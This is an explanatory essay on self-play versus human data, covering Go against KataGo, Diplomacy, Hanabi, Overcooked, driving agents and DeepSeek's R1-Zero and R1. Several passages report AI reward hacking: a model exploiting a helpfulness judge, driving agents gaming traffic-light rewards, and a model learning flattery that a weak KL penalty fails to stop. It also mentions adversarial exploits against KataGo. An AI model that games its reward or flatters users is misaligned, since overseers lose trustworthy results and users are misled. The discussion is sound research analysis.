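Suppose the sequence took up 25 of Shin's 145 moves, and that he played all of them correctly from memory. If he had needed to work out all 145 moves, he could have lost an average of 0.124 points per move before his 18-point lead was gone. With only 120 to work out, he could lose an average of 0.15 points on each, about a fifth more. A correct and predictable reply does an agent no harm against a perfect opponent, but it can give a fallible opponent fewer chances to make mistakes.

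The plan didn't decide the game by itself. Shin was still ahead after 150 moves, but he cut off some of KataGo's stones at move 160 and the position became complicated. He said he thought at one point that he was going to lose. He recovered and won by 4.5 points.

KataGo opened the third game differently, so Shin could not repeat the second. He built up territory with little fighting. An AI estimate of his chance of winning never fell below 99%, according to 일간스포츠's *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* (2026). 이데일리's *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) quotes him as saying he played his own Go instead of imitating AI.

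Shin took advantage of a general habit as well as a particular sequence. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, citing an interview in The Korea Economic Daily, reports his view that AI is "too perfect" because it won't gamble when it falls behind. The page is a secondary source and gets the date of the second game wrong, but the remark fits how an ordinary self-play program works. Its search assumes that the opponent will spot a trap as readily as the program would.

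KataGo has a handicap mode intended to help with this. During training for this mode, one copy of the program searches more than the other, so it can learn moves that a weaker searcher is likely to answer badly. Morse suspected that the mode was on because the first game opened strangely, but he also told Lantz that the organisers had turned some of the handicap features down. He expects them to make KataGo more aggressive in a future match. If they do, Shin's plan may work less well.

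Shin won partly by knowing which good moves KataGo would play, whereas Pelrine's cyclic attack relied on a terrible mistake that the program makes repeatedly.

Shin's win doesn't show that KataGo is exploitable in the strict sense, which would mean that an opponent can hold it to a worse result than perfect play by both sides would give. KataGo had 18 points to make up, so perfect play by both sides would almost certainly end in a loss for it, and losing every such game would be no worse than that.

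The match is also weak evidence about an even contest. Shin started about 18 points ahead and won the third game by 11.5, so KataGo gained only about 7 points on him. Morse doesn't think this means Shin could have kept an even game close, although the gain is close to the 7.5 points White normally gets for playing second. KataGo might also have played differently without such a large deficit. Shin concluded in Busan Ilbo's *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”* (2026) that he had narrowed the gap, not beaten AI.

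### Using models of people against people

KataGo's handicap mode models the human opponent as a weaker copy of KataGo. This could be a poor substitute, because a self-play program that searches less doesn't necessarily make the mistakes a person would. The weaker copy also doesn't account for which sequences professionals have memorised. A good model of professional play might have predicted that Shin would handle the Flying Dagger correctly, and a program using it could have searched for a less familiar variation.

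Human-imitative models could therefore make programs much better at beating people. A chess program could search as KataGo's adversary did, but use Maia, set to the opponent's rating, to predict the opponent's replies. It could then look for moves that players at that level tend to answer badly.

An accurate model of its opponents helps a losing program decide when to set a trap. Suppose the program's soundest move gives it a 10% chance of winning, while a trap wins if the opponent misses it and loses otherwise. If the model predicts that 30% of players at the opponent's level will miss the trap, setting it triples the program's chances. Against a stronger player who would miss it only 5% of the time, the sound move is better.

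Maia and the blunder-prediction networks show that human mistakes are regular enough for this to be plausible. People can already play versions of Leela on Lichess that start without a rook or the queen and are good at setting traps. Murgoci and colleagues similarly suggest that their work could be a basis for tools that help poker players find weaknesses in their opponents' strategies and their own.

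The same traps should work on agents that imitate people, and sometimes more reliably. If 40% of players choose a losing move in some position, while 35% choose one good reply and 25% choose another, most players avoid the trap. But Maia plays the most popular move, so a perfectly accurate version of it would choose the losing move every time. It would, however, avoid any mistake that is less popular than a good move. A person may remember the trap next time, but Maia will repeat the mistake until someone retrains it.

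Choosing moves with the same probabilities as people do would bring the failure rate back down to 40%. Adding search could lower it further, though search also makes a program less human-like.

An attacker may be able to predict where an agent that copies people will go wrong without having access to it, by using books of opening traps, a database of amateur games or a different model trained on similar players. Finding KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones, by contrast, took a large training run against KataGo itself. Copying people may make an agent's mistakes less strange, but many opponents will already know some of them.

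## What does human data add when agents must work with people?

An agent usually gains nothing from being predictable to an opponent, but when the players share a goal, a partner who can't predict the agent may spoil the result for both.

Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each must go to the station or the market without contacting the other. They score 1 if they choose the same place and 0 if they don't. Both places are equally good, so going to the station is a convention, meaning one of several equally workable ways of acting together. A convention helps only if the partners share it.

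Suppose a program learns this game by self-play and goes to the station with probability $p$. When it plays with a copy of itself, going to the station earns $p$ on average and going to the market earns $1-p$. If its random starting weights give $p = 0.51$, the station earns slightly more, so training raises $p$, which makes the station better still, until the program always goes there. A second program that starts at $p = 0.49$ ends up always going to the market. Each program scores 1 with a copy of itself and 0 with the other.

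If nine in ten people go to the station, one of these programs averages 0.9 with people and the other averages 0.1. Choosing at random would average 0.5 with any partner. More self-play wouldn't show which program does better with people, because both already play their training game perfectly. Data from five people would usually be enough, since a program that copied their majority choice would go to the station 99% of the time.

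Two-player zero-sum games don't have this coordination problem. Two programs that have learned different perfect strategies will each still get at least the value of the game when they play each other. In the meeting game, "both go to the station" and "both go to the market" are both equilibria, but if one player goes to the station and the other to the market, they fail to meet. Language is an extreme case. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that agents that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not speak English.

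### Diplomacy from scratch

The board game Diplomacy mixes competition with cooperation. Seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk.

Attacks often need support from another unit, which may belong to another player. The support order must name the exact move it supports. Two players who both want to take a province can therefore fail if one moves army A while the other supports army B. Either plan would have worked if both had chosen it, as with the station and the market.

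In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA from random networks, without human games. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible actions in a turn, so DORA uses a policy network to generate a small set of candidates. It then computes an approximate equilibrium among them, using a value network to evaluate the resulting positions. It also looks for better candidates by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units. Both networks then learn from the results, much as in AlphaZero.

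The team first tried DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria. It scored 87% over 26 games against top players of that version, or 78% after a correction for luck. But when the team froze DORA and trained an opponent to exploit it, the opponent won 90.5% of games. Letting DORA search for extra candidate actions during play reduced this only to 85.8%. So DORA, like KataGo, was both superhuman and highly exploitable.

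In the seven-player game, each player's score is the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equal players would average 14.3%. The team tested DORA against SearchBot, which looks one turn ahead using networks trained on human games. The team also built a "human-start" agent, which learned by self-play but took its candidate actions during training from a network that imitated people. In each test, one agent played against six copies of another.

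| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | A second DORA | 7.5% |
| A second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among human-like players, while a human-like player among six DORAs was almost helpless. Strength alone can't explain this, since whichever agent was outnumbered by DORAs did badly. The last two rows are the best evidence that conventions were responsible, because the two DORAs differed only in their random seeds, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that self-play had probably found different equilibria in different runs, and that some of these equilibria work much better than others with human-like partners.

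### Rewarding success while staying close to people

An agent that only imitates people would know their conventions but would also copy their mistakes. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) combined imitation with search, in a method they call piKL. This is a form of human regularisation. Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that a human-imitative model gives to action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the expected reward. The agent chooses its own probabilities $\pi(a)$ to maximise

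$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human model. It is zero when the agent's choice probabilities match the model's and grows as they differ more. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward the agent will give up to stay close to the human model.

To solve this, differentiate with respect to each $\pi(a)$ while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. At the maximum, $Q(a) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$ has the same value for every action, which gives

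$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}$$

The agent starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose people choose action X 90% of the time and action Y 10% of the time, but Y has a reward 0.1 higher.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Agent's probability of choosing Y |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 23.2% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% |

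If X and Y are worth the same, the exponential factors cancel and the agent chooses as people do, whatever the weight. The method suits conventions because the human model determines the choice between equally good options. Reward matters more as the difference in reward between the options grows. For example, if 60% of people choose a blunder that lowers the reward by 0.5, an agent with $\lambda = 0.1$ makes it only 1% of the time.

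In Diplomacy, the reward for an action depends on what the other players do at the same time. The program therefore repeatedly updates every player's action probabilities, using the average reward from the choices so far, and then plays its average strategy.

Jacob and colleagues needed no new algorithm for chess and Go, because AlphaZero-style search already pulls the program towards its policy network, and the constant $c$ in the search formula controls how strongly. They used a network trained to imitate humans as the policy network and ran 50 simulations per move. With the best setting of $c$, search raised the chess imitator Maia 1900's accuracy in predicting the moves of players at its own level from 53.2% to 54.3%. The accuracy of a Go network trained on professional games rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some settings, the program predicted human moves better and also won more than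 90% of games against the same network without search.

This qualifies the finding by Maia's creators that adding search made the program less human-like. The effect of search depends on how strongly it is pulled towards the human network. When the pull was weak, search reduced Maia's accuracy, to 52.4% for Maia 1900 and from 51.1% to 47.4% for Maia 1100. The gains were larger for stronger players, presumably because they look further ahead.

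In Diplomacy, piKL with $\lambda = 0.1$ predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored about 1.4 times as much against six imitators. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it slightly outscored search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. DORA's first choice matched people's orders only 29.1% of the time. Unlike in chess, training from scratch produced an agent, DORA, that played very differently from people and did worse with human-like partners.

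### Diplodocus among people

Bakhtin and colleagues then used piKL during training as well as during play. They changed DORA's training so that each equilibrium calculation penalized straying from one fixed model of human play, and called the resulting agent Diplodocus.

To allow for differences between players, Diplodocus draws their $\lambda$ from a range of values when it predicts their moves, so some simulated players stick closely to human habits and others mainly pursue reward. Diplodocus itself plays with a low $\lambda$, looking for strong moves while expecting the others to behave roughly like people.

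The team tested four agents in a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Agent | Use of human data | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout training | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker penalty throughout training | 26% | 3 |
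| BRBot | Trained against a human-imitative model | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

DORA scored close to the 14.3% expected of an average player, although it had reached a superhuman level in the two-player version. The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, small enough to separate Diplodocus from DORA but too large to separate it from BRBot or the best human players. Three experts also judged anonymised games, and all of them picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

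BRBot's respectable result shows that an agent can use human data without imitating people. It learned to respond to a model of people, with no penalty for departing from human play. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, such an agent can overfit to the model, which blunders badly more often than people do.

Human data at the start of training was less useful than a lasting penalty for departing from human play. The team retrained an agent that first imitated people and then learned by unrestricted self-play, and its moves became less like people's as training went on. Against a mixed group of programs, its average score was 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28–29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. Keeping the human-trained network as the source of candidate actions during training raised its score to 20%.

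### A shared kitchen and a card game

Diplomacy players are still rivals, but in Overcooked two players share a kitchen and a score, and have to prepare and serve soups without getting in each other's way. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll et al. (2019) trained some agents through self-play and others with a partner model that mimicked human players.

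The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the human model, they did significantly worse than the agents designed for it. That comparison favoured those agents, but the same pattern appeared less strongly with real people. Carroll and colleagues found that the benefit came from adapting to what the partner was doing. A self-play agent tends to act as if its partner were a copy of itself.

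In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players can see their partner's cards but not their own. They build five coloured piles in numerical order, for at most 25 points, and may give only a limited number of hints about colour or number. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal meaning. Two copies of a program might learn, for example, that "this card is red" means "play your oldest card", a convention that would work between them but that other partners wouldn't understand.

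In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues collected published scores that show how much this matters. A dash means no score with people was available.

| Learned agent | With its own copy | With other agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA | 22.7 | 1.0 | – |
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD with an auxiliary task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
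| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

Testing conditions varied, so small differences mean little, but the four agents' scores with unfamiliar partners range from 1 to 22.5, even though all four are about equally good with their own copies. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) likewise reports that learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when paired. Even the agents that worked well with other programs did much worse with people.

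Other-Play was designed to work with partners it had not trained with. Siu and colleagues expected people to do better with it than with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules, and to like it more. Each of 29 participants played three games with each agent without knowing which was which, and answered questions about trust, reliability and whether they understood the agent's intentions.

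The scores did not differ significantly, but participants preferred SmartBot on nearly every question and generally viewed Other-Play negatively. A team's score can therefore fail to reflect how hard a person finds it to work with an agent. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest difference in scores. Many participants also considered themselves experienced players and may have had firm expectations about what a hint means.

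SmartBot did not learn from recorded human games either; its human prior was the rules someone wrote. A Hanabi program's rules can directly specify when to give a hint and how to respond to one. In chess, by contrast, Stockfish's hand-written rules helped it find strong moves through search but did not make those moves easy to predict.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) also uses human regularisation. It first models Hanabi players of varying skill, then trains an agent to play well with them. Throughout, it penalises departures from the same imitation model, which keeps the agent from drifting away from human conventions.

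### Varied partners instead of human data

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse (2021) tested Fictitious Co-Play, a method for training an agent to play Overcooked with people without using recordings of human play. The researchers first train a group of self-play agents and save copies of each at several points in training. They then train a new agent to do as well as possible with all of these copies as partners.

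The separately trained partners have different conventions, and the early copies are clumsy. The new agent can't assume its partner is skilled or follows any particular plan, so it has to watch and adapt. AlphaStar's league also used saved copies, but as opponents to beat.

When paired with people, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored significantly higher than agents trained by ordinary self-play or in a population that trained together. They also beat an agent trained with a human-imitative model, and people strongly preferred them to all three. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that working with people requires human data. Human data could still help, because the comparison depends on how good the human model was. A model that copies only typical behaviour may also prepare an agent for a narrower range of partners than a varied population does.

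Training with varied partners can replace human data when an agent can recognise its partner's convention in time to follow it, but the agent won't learn from those partners which convention people use. In the meeting game, suppose half of the training partners go to the station and half to the market. If the agent can see which way its partner sets off, it will learn to follow, and it will do well with people too. If it must choose without seeing anything, its average score with those partners can't exceed 0.5, however long it trains.

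Training partners can be varied and still lack preferences that human players have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which onion soup earns the most points but the human player prefers to cook with tomatoes. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play added onions anyway, producing worthless mixed soups. Its training partners had all learned to maximise the game's score, so none had preferred tomatoes. The proposed remedy is to include partners with different preferences, even ones that lower the score.

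Another approach is to deliberately make the partners' conventions differ. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people. In one kitchen layout, its own agent, CoMeDi, was the only one to beat people's average score with an expert human partner, though the result was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.045$). Of 5,000 situations CoMeDi met while working with people, 2,349 clearly matched one particular convention from its training. Self-play had evidently produced some of the ways people cook together, but more than half of the situations did not clearly match any one convention.

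### Difficult partners that still want to succeed

Researchers could also look for weaknesses in a cooperative agent by training an adversary against it, as Wang's team did with KataGo. But a partner can always ruin a shared task. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*.

Their example resembles the meeting game, except that the second player can also vandalise both meeting places. Each player then loses a point wherever the first one goes. An adversary that minimises the first player's score will always do this. The first player learns nothing from it, because no choice would have helped.

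Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its strategy must be a best response to at least one possible partner. If $O(\pi)$ measures how well strategy $\pi$ achieves the adversary's aim, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; O(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } \pi \in \text{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some partner } \pi'$$

where $\text{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'$. Vandalism is never a best response, so the rule excludes it. Going to the market is a best response to someone who goes to the market. The adversary can therefore go there whenever the first player favours the station, and the first player learns to divide its choices equally, which guarantees an average of at least 0.5 with any rational partner.

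This condition is hard to enforce directly while training a neural network. Rational Policy Gradient instead gives the adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator learns to behave so that the adversary, after training with it, does badly with the agent under test. The researchers discard the manipulator when training ends.

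In experiments on cooperative games, the rationality condition prevented self-sabotage and produced agents that were more robust to different partners. It also revealed real weaknesses in agents that others had already trained. In zero-sum games the condition changes nothing, because hurting an opponent is already a best response.

Robustness to all rational partners is still a different aim from fitting in with people. In the meeting game, an agent trained for robustness averages 0.5 with everyone. An agent that knows people usually go to the station averages 0.9 with them, but scores 0 with the unusual person who always goes to the market.

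### Self-play on the road

Traffic is full of conventions, such as which side to drive on and how much space to leave. A driving agent trained by self-play has no reason to prefer the left or the right, and it may drive very close to other cars because it has trained only with copies of itself, which react exactly as it would.

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) tested how much a little human data would help. They trained an imitation model on 30 minutes of recorded driving, then trained agents by self-play with a small KL penalty for departing from that model. The agents earned a reward only for reaching their destination. Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested them on 10,000 unseen nine-second traffic scenes, first with the agent controlling every car, and separately with it controlling one car while the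 rest replayed the recorded human driving.

| Training | Collisions, agent controls every car | Collisions among recorded drivers | Goal reached among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
| Imitation only | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |

The self-play agent collided three times as often when recorded human drivers replaced its copies. The penalty roughly halved its collision rate with those drivers, and the agent reached its goal much more often than the imitator it had learned from. On the training scenes, the penalty also brought its paths about 60% closer to those of the human drivers and lowered its rate of reaching the goal by about one percentage point. But recorded drivers never brake or swerve in response to the agent, so real drivers would have avoided some of the collisions.

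The case for training without human driving data comes from Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a single network to control cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. The network beat the best specialised programs on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On Waymax, a benchmark based on recordings of real traffic, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and the team judged that only five of those collisions were both avoidable and the network's fault.

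People did not control the other cars in these tests, although the paper describes the task as driving among human drivers. On Waymax, the cars followed the routes of recorded drivers while a simple formula set their speed. Another formula controlled the cars in the second benchmark, and hand-written rules controlled them in the third. The most striking figure, an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from a simulation in which every road user was a copy of the same network, set to prioritise safety. These results show that the agent copes with several kinds of unfamiliar traffic, but they are weaker evidence of how it would drive among people than a test with human partners would be.

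Gigaflow's agent also had other human priors. It earned rewards for staying aligned with its lane and lost points for running red lights, passing stop signs and accelerating or braking too sharply. A person chose each of these terms, and some directly encode traffic conventions. Training also varied the weight of each term between drivers, and no driver could see the others' weights. Some drivers were cautious, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. The agent therefore practised with varied partners, as in Fictitious Co-Play.

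This recipe is not easy to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on agents built on Gigaflow's ideas and trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to use them on real roads. The agents did worse than Gigaflow's on the two benchmarks tested. They found loopholes in the reward at traffic lights, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. But they almost always turned from the correct lane, and they got through junctions without collisions.

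In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used the human penalty again, with far more self-play, about 60 years of simulated driving. The reward was still simple, but the agents now lost a point for colliding or leaving the road. The table shows how the agents did among recorded drivers in 10,000 new scenes.

| Result | Self-play | Self-play with 30 minutes of human data |
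|---|---|---|
| Collisions that were the agent's fault | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reached the goal without either | 96.7% | 96.8% |

Human data cut the collisions that the agent caused by two-thirds, but the agent left the road more often, so its overall success rate hardly changed. Its collisions were also less violent, as the largest change in speed at impact fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second. Increasing the human data to 30 hours did not clearly reduce the collisions in which the agent was at fault any further. That makes sense if the agent mainly uses human data to learn which conventions people follow, which takes few examples, and gains its skill through self-play.

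Pure self-play's collision rate among recorded drivers fell from 27.3% in the 2024 study to 2.7% in the later one. The two studies used different simulators, rewards and choices of which car to control, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that more practice and a penalty for crashing can remove most collisions without human data.

Part of the remaining benefit may have little to do with conventions. The reward encouraged agents to arrive as soon as possible, and the pure self-play agents drove very fast, finishing in 38 time steps on average, compared with 64 for agents with the human penalty. A speed limit in the reward might have prevented some of the same collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues see human data as advantageous because nobody has to think of such rules one by one. They count nine individually tuned reward terms in Gigaflow.

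Researchers disagree about how closely a driving agent should follow people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that agents which only maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely, and it uses a large model of human driving to guide self-play. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that a penalty for departing from human driving ties an agent to the recorded behaviour and keeps self-play from exploring beyond it. The penalty's effect on safety may depend on the situation. In the 200 hardest scenes for interaction between vehicles, the agents with human data caused collisions 2.1–2.8% of the time, although they did better than pure self-play. Recorded drivers can cut in front of the agent but can't respond to what it does next, so a test of whether people can anticipate these agents would need human drivers who can react.

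## Does the question carry over to language models?

Half an hour of recorded human driving was enough to make a self-play driver cause fewer crashes. A language model starts with vastly more human data, because in pretraining it learns to predict the next piece of text in documents that are mostly human-written. When researchers say they trained such a model "without human data", they usually mean that it saw no human demonstrations during later reinforcement learning.

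The closest equivalent of AlphaGo Zero is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of R1-Zero and a related model, R1, which also learned from examples of reasoning edited for human readers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) went further by having a model write its own practice problems. The table compares what these models and AlphaZero took from people.

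| System | Pretrained on human text | Practised on problems from people | Shown human-style reasoning after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| R1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Yes | No | No |
| AlphaZero | No | No, only the rules of the game | No |

All three language models learned from human data before their later training, so they can only help to show what happens when a model that has already learned from people stops getting human examples.

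### How R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages and e-books. The team gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic with answers a computer could check. The model had to write out its reasoning before its answer. It earned rewards for correct answers and for using the right format, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

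The model wrote 16 responses to each question. If response $i$ earned reward $r_i$, training gave it an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}$$

and made responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

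Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that sometimes succeeds. At the start of this training, the model scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. If it solves a problem at that rate, 16 attempts have a 93% chance of including a correct answer. A network with random weights would write gibberish and almost never earn a reward, much as random play in StarCraft rarely leads to a win. Guo and colleagues say that V3-Base had seen a lot of mathematics and code, which let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned from those models indirectly.

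After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the AIME, well above the average human competitor. Taking its most common answer over several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Its responses grew to thousands of tokens, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The model began to check its work without being shown how during reinforcement learning, although its pretraining text must contain many examples of people doing so.

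The team had left out demonstrations because human solutions often omit reflection and checking. Records of Go games have a similar gap, since they contain the players' moves but not their reasons.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model mixed them because V3-Base had learned mostly from those two languages. If so, even this odd behaviour came partly from human data. The reward also didn't favour keeping to one language.

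### What R1 added

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages, with a named intermediate model after each of the first three:

1. The team collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions. People rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. V3-Base then learned to imitate these examples, which produced Dev1.
2. Dev1 went through reinforcement much like R1-Zero's, with an added reward for keeping to one language. This produced Dev2.
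3. Dev2 generated about 600,000 correct examples of reasoning. The team added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained V3-Base on the whole set to produce Dev3.
4. Dev3 had 1,700 more steps of reinforcement. In the last 400, some rewards came from models trained to judge whether a response was helpful and safe.

Because the first examples started as R1-Zero's own solutions, people contributed more to the style than to the method. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I", which users find more engaging. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, since the style mainly reflects DeepSeek's choices. Readers may find R1's reasoning easier to follow but be no better at predicting its answers.

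The table shows how each version scored. Newer models have long since overtaken these results, but few developers have published such a detailed comparison.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
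| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |

R1 is much better than R1-Zero at following instructions and programming, but R1-Zero is ahead on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. Their AIME scores differ by only 1.9 percentage points, or about half a problem on a test of 30.

Dev1 did poorly at mathematics, but it had only been trained to imitate examples and had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Dev2 had, so it is a fairer comparison with R1-Zero. It scored lower than R1-Zero on both mathematics tests and the science test. This would fit DeepSeek's suspicion that human-style examples limit what a model discovers. But Dev2 also had to keep to one language, so we can't tell which change lowered its scores.

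The language reward is simply the share of words in the right language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

The team added this to the other rewards. If a correct answer earns 1, writing a tenth of the reasoning in another language lowers the total reward by 0.1. Switching languages that much raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points, so training should remove mixing that helps less than that.

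To measure how the language reward affected performance, the team trained a smaller model with and without it. With the reward, the model kept to one language throughout. Its mathematics scores were about the same, and its programming scores were slightly lower. The reward therefore improved readability by this measure with little loss in performance, but the measure only counts words, and reasoning written entirely in English can still be impossible to follow.

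Without the reward, the smaller model mixed languages more and more as training went on, even though it had started from the same readable examples as R1. A Diplomacy agent that began by imitating people also drifted away from human behavior during self-play. In both cases, human examples at the start had less effect than a reward or penalty applied throughout training.

### What a KL penalty can prevent

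Reinforcement learning for language models often includes the same kind of penalty as human-regularised search in Diplomacy. The model loses reward as its responses become less like those of a reference model, and the weight $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty, as $\lambda$ did in Diplomacy. When the reference model was pretrained on human text, this is a form of human regularisation. The best trade-off between reward and penalty again comes from multiplying the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward $r$, here $e^{r/\beta}$, and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

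Suppose a flawed reward gives 1 to a useless trick and 0 to every other response, and the reference model produces the trick once in a million responses.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | How often the trained model uses the trick |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |
| 0.001 | Practically always |

A strong penalty keeps the trick rare, but it would suppress a correct solution just as much if that solution were equally rare in the reference model and earned the same reward. The penalty depends only on how far the model has moved from its reference, not on whether the change is an improvement or an exploit.

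The KL penalty also gives little protection against faults common in human writing. If the reference model flatters the user in 20% of its responses, a model that always flatters but is otherwise unchanged has a KL divergence of $\log 5 \approx 1.6$ from it. With $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty is only 0.0016, so a tiny bias towards flattery in the reward would outweigh it.

DeepSeek used a $\beta$ of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, because long training can take a model far from where it started. After the first replacement, the penalty only limited how quickly the model moved away from the original, human-trained one, and no longer pulled the model back towards it. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, the trick would appear in 2.2% of responses by the first replacement and 99.8% by the second, if training reached the best trade-off each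 time.

DeepSeek defended against flawed rewards mainly by using checks that are hard to fool, such as comparing an answer with the known solution or running a program on test cases. The team avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning because a model can learn to exploit their mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. They saw this happen with the network that judged helpfulness. During training, the reward rose while the model's results on programming contests got worse. A fixed judge is vulnerable in much the same way as the frozen KataGo network, because training against it can find whatever mistakes it makes.

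Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek could do without human demonstrations where a computer could check the answer. For tasks such as writing, which have no reliable automatic check, they relied on human-annotated examples and kept reinforcement learning short, training R1 on rewards from judge models for only 400 steps.

### A model that sets its own problems

R1-Zero still needed a supply of problems and answers. The Absolute Zero Reasoner makes its own, using one model to propose and solve tasks. Each task involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. The solver has to work out one of the three from the other two, and the computer runs the code to check the answer.

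The proposer earns more for tasks that the solver finds difficult but not impossible. If the solver succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

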